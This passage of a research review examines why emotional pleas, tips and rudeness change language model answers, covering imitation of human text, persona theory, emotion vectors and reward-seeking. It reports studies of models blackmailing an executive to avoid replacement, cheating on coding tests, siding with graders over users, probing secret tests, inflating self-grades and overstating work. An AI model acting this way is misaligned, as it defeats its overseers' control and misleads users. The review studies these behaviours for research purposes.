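Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson (2010), in *Why Pay?*, found a similar pattern in 400 paid questions at Mahalo Answers, where anyone could reply and the asker paid for the best answer. Questions priced at $2 or more drew longer answers than those priced at $1, but the best answers were not clearly better. Answers were also longer when independent raters thought the asker sincerely wanted one. This is the closest match in human text to the argument from resemblance, because a larger payment and an impression of need both went with longer answers.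 However, the raters judged sincerity from the whole question, so the finding doesn't show that a plea alone would have the same effect.

*Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites*, a study of several question-and-answer sites, found by contrast that paying more improved quality. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because that study's raters judged each official answer together with other users' comments. The raters were also not information specialists, and non-specialists tend to be more impressed by length.

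Stack Overflow users can offer a kind of tip too, by putting up some of their own reputation points as a bounty for an answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Bounties on Technical Q&A Sites* that 65.5% of questions with a bounty got a satisfactory answer, compared with 48.9% of those without. Larger bounties had higher success rates, from about 63% for the smallest to 88% for the largest, but didn't bring solutions any faster.

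The site also displays questions with bounties in a special tab, where more people see them, so the points may not have motivated anyone. The imitation account doesn't depend on whether they did, because a text predictor learns what tends to follow what, whatever the reason. Even if bounties precede good answers only because more people see the question, a model could still learn to follow a bounty with a good answer.

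### The assistant as a character

The example with careful and casual exchanges left out who is answering. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. One would then predict a plea's effect by asking how this character would respond. A conscientious person would probably take more care on hearing that someone's job was at risk, but might ignore a stranger's offer of $200. The persona selection model therefore gives no reason to expect pleas and tips to work equally well.

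Some of the best evidence comes from training with strange side effects. In experiments that Marks and colleagues review, training a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests also made it express a desire to harm people. The two behaviors have no technical connection, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious, presumably because complying with such a request isn't a sign of bad character.

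Assistants also behave like humans in ways that no developer seems to have wanted. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did. Training on scores seems unlikely to produce this pattern of panic and worse reasoning, but a model that had learned how people behave under pressure might well show it.

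A third kind of evidence comes from models' internal activity, where researchers have found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end, and it then behaves less like an assistant. So an emotional prompt might affect answers by weakening the Assistant character, which could easily make them worse.

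Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and one of their experiments shows that it needs at least some qualification. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user announced a coin flip. On heads, the user would ask it to calculate the odds of a dice roll, a task the model usually prefers, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base version of the model showed no such preference in most variants of the test.

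The user, not the Assistant, was supposed to be speaking at that point, so a pure text predictor should have treated the coin as fair. Marks and colleagues consider two explanations possible. The Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or the model may have preferences of its own outside any character.

They also discuss mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They attribute these to the limits of the underlying model, much as an author's ignorance can show in a character's speech. This explanation is plausible, but it means that almost any error can fit the persona selection model. The theory is easier to test on deliberate behavior, such as how the Assistant treats a user who offers it money.

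### Representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

If models respond to emotional wording because they have learned how people behave, they may contain some internal record of the relevant emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as happiness and desperation. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a characteristic pattern called an emotion vector.

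The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As it rose toward a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

Another test used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. The vectors' activity just before the model began its answer correlated more strongly with the answer's emotional tone (0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The model therefore seems to prepare an emotional tone for its reply rather than just copying the user's.

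The team tested whether the vectors affect behavior by artificially strengthening or weakening them, which is called steering. They first had the model choose between two activities at a time and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile" strengthened.

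Steering also changed more serious behavior, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research. In a set of fictional scenarios, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. Steering had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. When "desperate" was strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained composed, so an emotion vector can influence an answer that contains no emotional language.

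Anthropic concludes that the emotion vectors come from pretraining but that post-training changes how active they are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. The vectors' origin in pretraining supports the imitation account's claim about where responses to emotion come from, but it doesn't rule out reward pursuit, since a model that pursued rewards could use the same representations.

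Other researchers dispute what the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story-writing procedure with twelve emotions, but represented each story only as an average of standard numerical representations of its words. This method identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, even when the writer was forbidden to name the emotion. So identifying the emotion in a story is weak evidence that a model has a deeper concept of it. The criticism doesn't apply to the Tylenol test, in which the words barely changed, or to the steering results.

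*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) considers whether the vectors are a proxy for the situation the model is in, such as having little time and no honest way to succeed. That would fit the imitation account equally well, because a model could learn from human text what people do in desperate situations without representing desperation itself. The imitation account is also compatible with the argument in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that the vectors change Claude's output without reorganizing its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals.

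The study provides a possible link between an emotional prompt and a changed answer, but steering intervenes much more directly than a sentence from a user. Nobody has shown that a line about someone's career activates any of these vectors enough to affect the answer. Even if it did, there is little reason to expect better work, since strengthening the "desperate" vector led to more cheating. Deaconu and colleagues also found worse code under pressure.

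### Winter laziness and moderate stress

If models imitate people closely, they might also imitate human lapses. In December 2023, some ChatGPT users thought the model had become lazy because people do less work before the holidays. A developer named Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same machine-learning coding task 954 times, with instructions that set the date in May for half the runs and in December for the other half. In his results, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the average response length was 4,298 with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, about 5% shorter.

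A t-test put the probability of seeing such a difference by chance at less than one in four million. But Lynch used only one task and two months, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks or about holidays. Text that mentions December might differ from text that mentions May in many ways. Testing all twelve months would have been more informative, because the holiday explanation predicts a dip in December and perhaps in August. The AI researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result and found no statistically significant difference.

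Lynch's figures also imply that the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to this one request had a standard deviation of about 15%, enough to make Theia Vogel's small tipping test unreliable.

A second test is whether stress affects models as it affects people. People often perform best under moderate stress and worse with very little or very much, a pattern known as the Yerkes–Dodson law. For *StressPrompt* (2024), Guobin Shen and colleagues wrote prompts based on psychological theories of stress, had people rate how stressful they were, and gave them to several language models before a range of tasks. They reported that the models also performed best with moderately stressful prompts and worse with those that were much less or more stressful.

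This resembles human behavior, but the wording of the prompts could explain it even if models don't imitate stress. A moderately stressful prompt is likely to mention high standards or a need to concentrate, which are useful instructions. A very stressful one may describe a crisis that distracts from the task, and a relaxing one may suggest that the result doesn't matter. Varying only the intensity of sadness produced no peak in the middle, but that didn't test the effect of stress. The fairest test would describe the same deadline in every prompt and change only the number of hours left.

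## Do the effects come from the original text or from later training?

Rude prompts hurt the assistant version of Llama 2 far more than its base model. Between the politest prompt and the rudest, the base model's score on exam questions fell by 3.5 percentage points and the assistant's by 26.7. Post-training seems to strengthen the effect of tone, though the assistant may have lost most of those points by refusing to answer insulting prompts. Post-training also includes imitating example answers, which alone can make models sensitive to a user's tone or feelings, so the result doesn't show that the assistant was seeking approval.

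### What a base model can show

A base model is trained only to predict text, not on scores for satisfying users. If a plea or an insult changes its answers, the cause must be something it learned from predicting text. An effect in a base model is therefore good evidence that imitation alone can produce it.

Finding no effect in a base model is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model may not answer the question at all. It may treat the question as the first item in a list and continue with more questions. An effect in a newer base model is also hard to interpret, because its pretraining text probably includes articles claiming that tips improve ChatGPT's answers, and the model could have learned the effect from them.

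If an effect appears only after post-training, the next step is to find which part of the training caused it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to do this for cognitive biases (departures from logical decision-making), in which researchers train different base models on each other's instruction data. If models trained on the same data end up with similar biases, the data probably caused them, but if each model keeps its own biases whichever data it receives, they probably came from pretraining. No one seems to have published a test like this for pleas, insults or tips.

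### Llama 2 before and after post-training

Yin and colleagues gave their eight levels of politeness to the base model of Llama 2 70B as well as to the chat version, which had learned from example answers and then gone through RLHF. These are the percentages of MMLU questions that each answered correctly:

| Version | 8 (politest) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 (rudest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
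| Base | 54.72 | 54.84 | 54.75 | 53.74 | 52.32 | 53.51 | 54.09 | 51.19 |
| Chat | 55.11 | 55.26 | 52.23 | 50.82 | 51.74 | 49.02 | 51.28 | 28.44 |

The base version of Llama 2 tended to do better with politer prompts, but most of the differences between politeness levels were not statistically significant. Excluding the abusive prompt, its scores varied by 2.5 points, while the chat version's varied by 6.2. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model's sensitivity to politeness comes mainly from post-training.

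The comparison has some flaws. The team reworded the base model's prompts to get usable answers, though they kept the meaning and the template. Their lenient scoring could also inflate the score of a base model that kept writing after it had answered. The ruder prompts also had firmer instructions not to give explanations. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, so the chat version may have reacted more strongly to those instructions even if politeness itself had no effect on it.

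A second test shows how a base model can look insensitive to tone because it can barely do the task. The models labeled sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in a detail such as a person's race or gender, and the team counted how often the two labels differed. Averaged over four kinds of detail, the chat version's rate rose from 11% with the second-rudest prompt to 24% with the rudest, while the base model's rose only from 63% to 67%. Choosing labels at random would give a rate of 67%, so the base model was already close to guessing and the rudest prompt could hardly make it worse.

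### Whether refusals explain the collapse

The chat version sometimes refused to answer exam questions that came with an insult. In the example Yin and colleagues published, it apologized for not answering questions with threats or derogatory terms and suggested rephrasing them respectfully. The team didn't report how often it refused. If it refused about 45% of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as it did at the second-rudest level, it would score about 28%, so refusals alone could explain the collapse in its score.

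The same insult barely changed how closely Llama 2's news summaries matched the reference versions, which would be very unlikely if the model had refused nearly half of the requests. Either it refused exam questions much more often than summary requests, or something else also lowered its exam score. To find out, the team would need to count the refusals and calculate accuracy on the remaining answers.

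Some of the other failures look more like human quarrels. GPT-3.5 responded to one Japanese insult by using the same rude word for "you" and arguing that writing out reasons is important. Swallow-70B, a Japanese model trained on example answers but not with RLHF, began one reply by repeating the insult, roughly "you bastard". Developers probably wouldn't reward such replies, but a model that had learned how people respond to abuse could easily produce them.

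### Chinese and Japanese prompts

If models learn manners from human text, the most effective tone might vary with the language. Yin and colleagues tested this with Chinese and Japanese exam questions:

| Language | Model | Politest prompt | Best prompt (level) | Rudest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | 20.85 | 23.41 (5) | 19.57 |
| Chinese | GPT-4 | 29.73 | 30.60 (4) | 29.90 |
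| Chinese | ChatGLM3 | 20.58 | 21.54 (6) | 20.67 |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 49.96 | 51.98 (2) | 44.80 |
| Japanese | GPT-4 | 71.98 | 73.63 (4) | 71.23 |
| Japanese | Swallow-70B | 38.23 | 39.30 (6) | 33.30 |

The Chinese scores are low partly because the official scoring tool counted questions the team had left out, so even a model that correctly answered every question it was given would have scored below 100.

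In Japanese and Chinese, the politest prompt never gave the best score, whereas in English it did for GPT-3.5. The rudest prompt gave the lowest score for all three models in Japanese, but only for GPT-3.5 in Chinese. The rudest Chinese prompt threatened to kill the model if it gave reasons, yet GPT-4 scored slightly higher with it than with the politest one.

Yin and colleagues think that models reflect the cultures whose languages they learn, and they apply this idea mainly to the length of summaries. ChatGLM3, whose main training language is Chinese, wrote summaries of similar length at the middle levels of politeness. They suggest this is because Chinese speakers pay little attention to tone unless it is extreme. The models' Japanese summaries tended to get longer somewhere in the middle of the politeness scale. They compare this to shop staff in Japan, who reply politely even when a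 customer speaks casually.

A simpler explanation for the exam scores, which Yin and colleagues suggest, is that exam questions in each language have a usual style and models do best when the prompt matches it. They note that Chinese exams don't use courteous requests, which fits the good results that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had with plain prompts. This would still be imitation, but of how exams are worded rather than how people respond to courtesy.

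The Japanese results give this explanation less support. The level 3 prompt uses *kotaeyo*, a form of "answer" that is common in Japanese exams. Yin and colleagues describe level 3 as one of Swallow-70B's two best levels, but it came fifth out of eight in their results. It also came fifth for GPT-4 and third for GPT-3.5.

The Japanese prompts also isolate the effect of politeness better than the English ones. The prompts from level 8 down to level 3 all included a statement that reasons were unnecessary, so the instruction about explanations stayed the same while the politeness changed. Each model's score varied by less than two points across those six levels, so there may be no cultural difference to explain.

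### Spanish and Hindi prompts

Mehta and colleagues also give a cultural explanation for their results, which come from a set of prompts called PLUM. They suggest that Spanish favors directness, because blunt challenges got the highest scores, and that Hindi favors indirect, deferential requests. But their statistical tests support a difference between tones only in Spanish, and the differences in English and Hindi could easily be due to chance.

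In Spanish, answers to blunt challenges scored 0.068 higher on average than answers to friendly requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly nine tenths of that gap comes from one of the eight automatic measures, which estimates the variety of topics in an answer. In new conversations, that measure averaged 0.63 for blunt challenges and 0.04 for friendly requests. Such a large difference could reflect how the answers were written or processed rather than their quality.

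The study's toxicity measure also weakens the comparison between languages. On a scale where 1 means no toxicity, it scored GPT-4o mini's answers in new conversations between 0.89 and 0.96 in English but between 0.30 and 0.59 in Hindi. The toxicity detector was built for English, so it probably misread the Hindi answers, which are unlikely to have been abusive.

All five models in the study had been through post-training, so even a real difference between languages could have come from either pretraining or post-training. The example answers and human raters used in post-training can reflect a culture's manners, just as pretraining text can.

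### Why comparing different models proves little

The EmotionPrompt paper, *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, compares models trained in different ways. On simple tasks without worked examples, it reports gains of 9.58 points for Vicuna, 6.00 for Llama 2 and 0.51 for BLOOM. Of these three, only Llama 2 had gone through RLHF. The paper attributes the difference between Vicuna and Llama 2 to their training, since they have the same size and architecture.

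Those gains, like the paper's headline figures, are for the best of the eleven added sentences. With the average sentence, Vicuna gained 5.65 points, Llama 2 gained 2.49 and BLOOM lost 3.72. The order reversed when the prompts included worked examples: BLOOM gained 4.05 points, Llama 2 3.12 and Vicuna 0.12. A lasting effect of RLHF should not depend so much on whether the prompt contains examples. The models also differed in their pretraining, and according to the paper, none of them was a base model.

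### Emotional behavior before and after post-training

A better comparison uses several base models and the assistants built from them. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied models that express distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In one test, they gave models unsolvable number puzzles and told them seven times that they were wrong. Google's Gemma 27B expressed strong frustration in more than 70% of these conversations, compared with below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

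To find out where this came from, the team tested the base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't reliably answer chat messages, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer and had all six models continue from the same openings. The openings paraphrased Gemma's frustrated answers, and stopped either before any emotion appeared or where it began.

The three base models expressed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was still neutral, 6% of the continuations from Gemma's assistant version became strongly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the other two assistants. The base models had therefore already learned to write this way, and post-training changed how often they did.

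Soligo and colleagues also found that Gemma expressed less frustration when they told it that it was naturally calm and that even proving a puzzle impossible would be a win. Its average frustration score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2 on a ten-point scale. This emotional wording had a clear effect, but they tested it only on the assistant and measured the tone of its answers, not their accuracy.

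*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in em dash use, a habit unrelated to emotion. Llama 3.1 8B's base model produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words and its assistant version produced none in about 9,000 words, while an OpenAI model used 14 per thousand words.

### Training without scores

Post-training can make a model more sensitive to feelings without using any scores. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* trained five assistants on replies from 1,617 real conversations, rewritten to be warmer while keeping their content. The assistants learned to imitate these replies, and nobody rated their own answers during the training.

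The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened for sad users. It also widened, from 7.4 to 8.9 percentage points, in an analysis that grouped several emotions together, but it stayed at 7.4 points when users described the stakes. The warmth training therefore made the models more sensitive to feelings but apparently not to stakes, which are closer to the sentence about the user's career.

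The researchers also trained two of the models on colder versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the test, so the extra training did not always make answers worse.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth itself was to blame. They trained models on a larger set of similar conversations, with and without warm rewriting. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. A DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82% to 59% with the warm replies and to 55% with the ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues argue that most of the harm came from training on conversations that were too different from the test questions. Their result is a good reason not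 to blame warmth for the whole increase in errors, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap grew when users expressed emotion.

### Two readings of a larger effect

If post-training makes a model more sensitive to tone, this may be because the people who write and rate answers have their own ideas about how to treat someone who is upset or abusive. The persona selection model is also a reason to expect larger effects after post-training. A base model can respond to an insult as many different characters, some of whom would ignore it. An assistant usually responds as one character, so the same reaction would appear more consistently.

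The other explanation is that training on scores taught the model to seek approval, and that it uses tone to predict which responses will be approved. Llama 2's refusals fit this explanation only if the model sought approval from its raters, since a refusal would be unlikely to please the user who asked the question. But the raters' scores may have made polite refusals more common without giving the model the aim of pleasing raters.

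RLHF doesn't seem to be necessary for tone to matter. Swallow-70B had not gone through RLHF, yet its score on the Japanese exam questions was 5.3 points lower with the rudest prompt than with the second-rudest. The drop was 7.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.9 for GPT-4, which had both gone through RLHF. The models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much RLHF adds to the effect.

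A direct test would measure one model's sensitivity to these prompts at three points: after pretraining, after training on example answers, and after training on scores. If most of the sensitivity appeared at the second point, approval-seeking learned from scores could not be the main cause. If it appeared only at the third, imitation and reward-seeking would both remain possible explanations. No one seems to have published this comparison for emotional appeals or promised tips.

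## Could a model that pursues rewards respond in the same way?

Yes, training on scores can make a model respond to a plea that offers it nothing, because raters may want a different kind of answer when something important is at stake. Similar effects from pleas and tips would therefore be evidence against a desire for money, but not against a desire for approval. Some models do adapt their behavior to what they believe a grader rewards, though the best evidence comes from programming tasks, not emotional prompts. A simpler explanation is that a cooperative assistant infers from the stakes how much care the user wants.

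### Money, approval and character

The least plausible version of the claim that a model pursues rewards is that it wants the money on offer. Post-training scores a model's answers but doesn't pay the model, so a desire for money would have to come from somewhere else. Promised tips have also mostly failed to improve answers. If money were the only motive, a sentence about the user's career should have no effect.

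A more plausible version is that the model seeks whatever its training rewarded, such as high ratings from people or a pass from an automatic test. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" to include a reward model during training, a scoring program during a test and a monitor of a deployed model. A plea offers a reward-seeking model nothing, but it may indicate which answer the grader would prefer.

The desire to please people or earn money could also belong to the assistant character. In the persona selection model, a language model resembles an author, whose characters can want money even if the author doesn't. A model writing as an eager employee might respond to a plea or a promised bonus. This explanation overlaps with the imitation account, because the character's motives come largely from human writing.

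Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views of how the underlying model relates to the assistant character. In one, the model has its own aims and plays the assistant only to serve them. In the other, the model works like a simulation engine that runs the character and has no aims of its own. A desire for approval could belong to the character or to the underlying model, and the answers might look the same in either case.

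Asking a model what it wants won't settle whether it pursues rewards. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a common example of a dangerous AI goal. They think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model borrowed it from stories about AI. A model that said it wanted a $200 tip could be borrowing that goal in the same way.

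### How training on scores could make pleas work

RLHF trains a language model to get high scores without moving too far from where it started. In symbols, it looks for the model π that will

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is a prompt, and y is an answer to it.
- π is the language model in training, which gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability.
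- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
- E is the average over the training prompts and the answers that π generates.
- π_ref is the reference model, a copy of the language model from the start of this stage.
- KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is zero if they are identical.
- β is a number that sets the penalty for moving away. As Lambert explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward.

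In this formula, a plea or a promised tip is only part of the prompt, x. A promised $200 does not itself add to the reward, r. But r depends on both the prompt and the answer, so the same answer can score well after an ordinary request and badly after a plea.

Suppose a model begins this stage with the tendencies from the earlier example of careful and casual exchanges. It gives a long answer to 39% of ordinary programming requests and to 47% of those that mention the user's career. Suppose also that raters mark short answers down by one point when someone's job is at stake, but don't care about length when the request is ordinary.

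The formula's exact solution is that training should multiply the odds of a long answer over a terse one by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores. With β = 1 and a one-point difference, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, which raises the chance of a long answer after a plea from 47% to 71%. For ordinary requests, the chance stays at 39%.

The plea now raises the chance of a long answer by 32 percentage points. Eight of those points existed before training on scores began, and the raters' scores added the other 24. With β = 5, the same scores would raise the chance of a long answer after a plea only from 47% to 52%.

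The imitation and reward-pursuit accounts can both be partly true, because training on scores starts with tendencies that the model learned from text, and the KL term penalizes large departures from them. The reference model has usually been trained on example answers, so it differs from the base model, but those answers are also text to imitate.

The same reasoning would explain refusals after insults, such as Llama 2's, if raters preferred a calm refusal to a normal answer when the prompt was abusive. A tip would make no difference if raters ignored it when scoring answers, unless the model treated it like other signs that quality mattered.

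However, the formula describes only which answers become more likely. A model could write more after a plea because training had strengthened that habit, or because it had worked out what a rater would want. Only in the second case would the model be pursuing approval.

### Does the training reward become a goal?

If Alex Turner's 2022 argument is right, training would more naturally produce the habit. In the example, training might have strengthened computations that link the mention of a job to checking the code more carefully, without any thought about raters.

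Turner argues that selecting for models that get high scores won't necessarily produce models that want high scores, even eventually, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies a high score. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a certain object, which is also the only red object in the room. Agents that want the reward, that object or red things would all get the same scores, so training would favor all three.

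Turner sets a demanding standard for a reward optimizer: it must reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that language models don't meet this standard, citing an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that Claude had no strong urge to tamper with its reward. But a model could care about approval and still leave the scoring system alone, just as most employees who want a good review don't try to forge one.

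Other writers think Turner's argument covers too few systems. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded outputs more likely without planning how to obtain reward. Lambert lists these methods among the standard tools of RLHF, so gwern's point about other algorithms doesn't refute Turner's argument about most chatbots.

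A stronger reply is that training on many different tasks may favor thinking about reward over learning a separate habit for each task. *physics of rl* develops this idea with a simple equation:

average reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about how to get reward, S is the average reward on those attempts, and L is the average reward on the rest. If S is higher than L, training increases p. But L also rises as the model learns habits suited to the task. If L reaches S soon enough, reasoning about reward never becomes common.

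In the simulations, reward-seeking took over once the tasks were varied enough. The tasks had to be more varied if the model rarely reasoned about reward to begin with. Variety may matter because a habit such as adding comments to code may be useless in a chess game, whereas considering what the grader will reward could help with both coding and chess.

That result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward initially works better than local habits and carries over to new tasks at least as well. The essay calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic, so the equation shows how reward-seeking could emerge but not how often it does. The result still suggests that Turner's example of a robot that tidies up trash may be a poor guide to models trained on thousands of different tasks.

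Some experiments that seem to show a desire for reward could also be explained by habit. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studied models that wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1, with the grade serving as the reward. A model earns the most reward by always giving itself a 1, however bad the answer is, and the models did inflate their grades. But training would strengthen a habit of writing high grades just as well as a desire for reward, so this result doesn't refute Turner's argument.

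### What clearer reward-seeking looks like

If a model is pursuing approval, its behavior should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues note a closely related approach in an earlier Anthropic study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which used invented documents to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer. The model then behaved accordingly. The study aimed to produce a model that exploited the biases of reward models, so it shows that training can create this kind of motive, but not that ordinary models have it.

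Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure the motive in models that nobody had deliberately given it to. Besides the test of broken promises, in which a late version of o3 mostly sided with its grader, they used matters of coding style with no right answer. One was whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,200 invented documents in which the grader preferred single quotes and another party preferred double. A second copy learned the opposite. The researchers then calculated:

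grader gap = rate of single quotes in the first copy − rate of single quotes in the second copy

If the copies behave the same way, the gap is zero. A gap of 100 percentage points would mean the model always followed the grader.

One experiment compared four intermediate versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. The documents set the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average, the grader's advantage over each of them grew during reinforcement learning. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any authority.

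The gap in the grader's favor was also larger in models known to have learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap was 33 points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that had learned to cheat.

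The method is less reliable on other tasks. The team trained one model to please users, but it still slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They think this model had learned its role poorly and that gpt-oss-120b favored the grader to begin with. The evidence that reward-seeking grows over time comes from a single training run, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

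In the promise-breaking experiment, the copy of the late version of o3 that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise about as often as the model had before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the other copy far more honest, even though its documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task.

Some models look for the grader without any such documents. One version of o3 added irrelevant text-processing code because a hidden grading file checked for it. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and steering the model against this representation changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

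This kind of reasoning seems rare in ordinary conversations. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about hidden oversight or scoring had become more common during o3's reinforcement learning, but in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. A model can seek a grader's approval without writing about the grader, so this figure doesn't rule out approval-seeking in everyday use. But there is little direct evidence that a typical reply to a plea involves thinking about a grader.

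*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the team behind the measurements, suggests that current models probably try to please the grader as an end in itself. The team's experiments can't confirm this, because a model that sought approval to avoid retraining would behave the same way.

### Habits or flexible pursuit

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggests that much of this behavior in everyday use is closer to a reflex than to the pursuit of a goal. Claude Opus often presents its work as more successful than it is. When a user complains, it readily acknowledges that this is unwelcome but hardly ever stops. If it were trying to satisfy the user, the complaint should change its behavior.

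One of the researchers behind the o3 measurements replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader will reward. The essay's writer agreed, but still argued that the problems people see in daily use are mostly reflexes. Both could be right, since a model may have fixed habits in chat and adapt more flexibly to its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation.

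A longer answer after a plea could easily be such a reflex. Raters might have scored fuller answers to worried users more highly, and the model could then give long answers even when a user would prefer a single line. The training reward would have caused this habit without the model pursuing reward. Imitation wouldn't fully explain the habit either, because it would come partly from the raters' scores and not only from human writing.

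### Why a promised tip is a weak test

A tip prompt mentions a reward that the model has no reason to connect with its training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example with a much closer connection in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

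That prompt described how a grader would score the answer and offered no money. The description gave the model a reason to do something the user didn't want. Offering a $200 tip for a correct answer doesn't describe the grading or give the model such a reason.

Researchers can also tell a model how they will score its work. In one of the prompts from *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) asked for a thank-you note and said they would score it by counting phrases like "grateful". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b often exploited scoring rules of this kind without special training. When the team trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, its cheating rate on a separate set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%.

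Information about scoring can therefore change a model's behavior when a promise of money usually doesn't. But a note full of the word "grateful" doesn't prove that the model was seeking reward, because it may have assumed that the user wanted a note that would score well.

A model that sought approval might also ignore a tip on purpose. When researchers wrote a prompt describing a conflict between users and a grader, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Similarly, a model might expect its grader to dislike an assistant that worked harder for money. The failure of tips is therefore strong evidence against a simple desire for payment, but only weak evidence against a desire for approval.

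### Stakes as information about what the user needs

A plea may change a model's response even if the model is neither imitating emotional exchanges nor seeking approval. Suppose two people ask for code to remove duplicate entries from a list. One is tidying a personal address book, and the other says that a mistake could cost them their job. A helpful programmer would give the first person a few lines of code, but for the second would probably also test unusual cases and suggest a backup. The programmer would use the sentence about the job as information, without expecting anything in return.

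The closest experimental support comes from a problem in early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, which taught models about the preferences of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain way of writing lists. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers call this belief transfer, and because of it their later experiments used two parties with opposing preferences. A model can therefore treat a fact about one thing as evidence of what someone else wants. It could likewise treat a plea or a tip as evidence that the user wants a careful answer.

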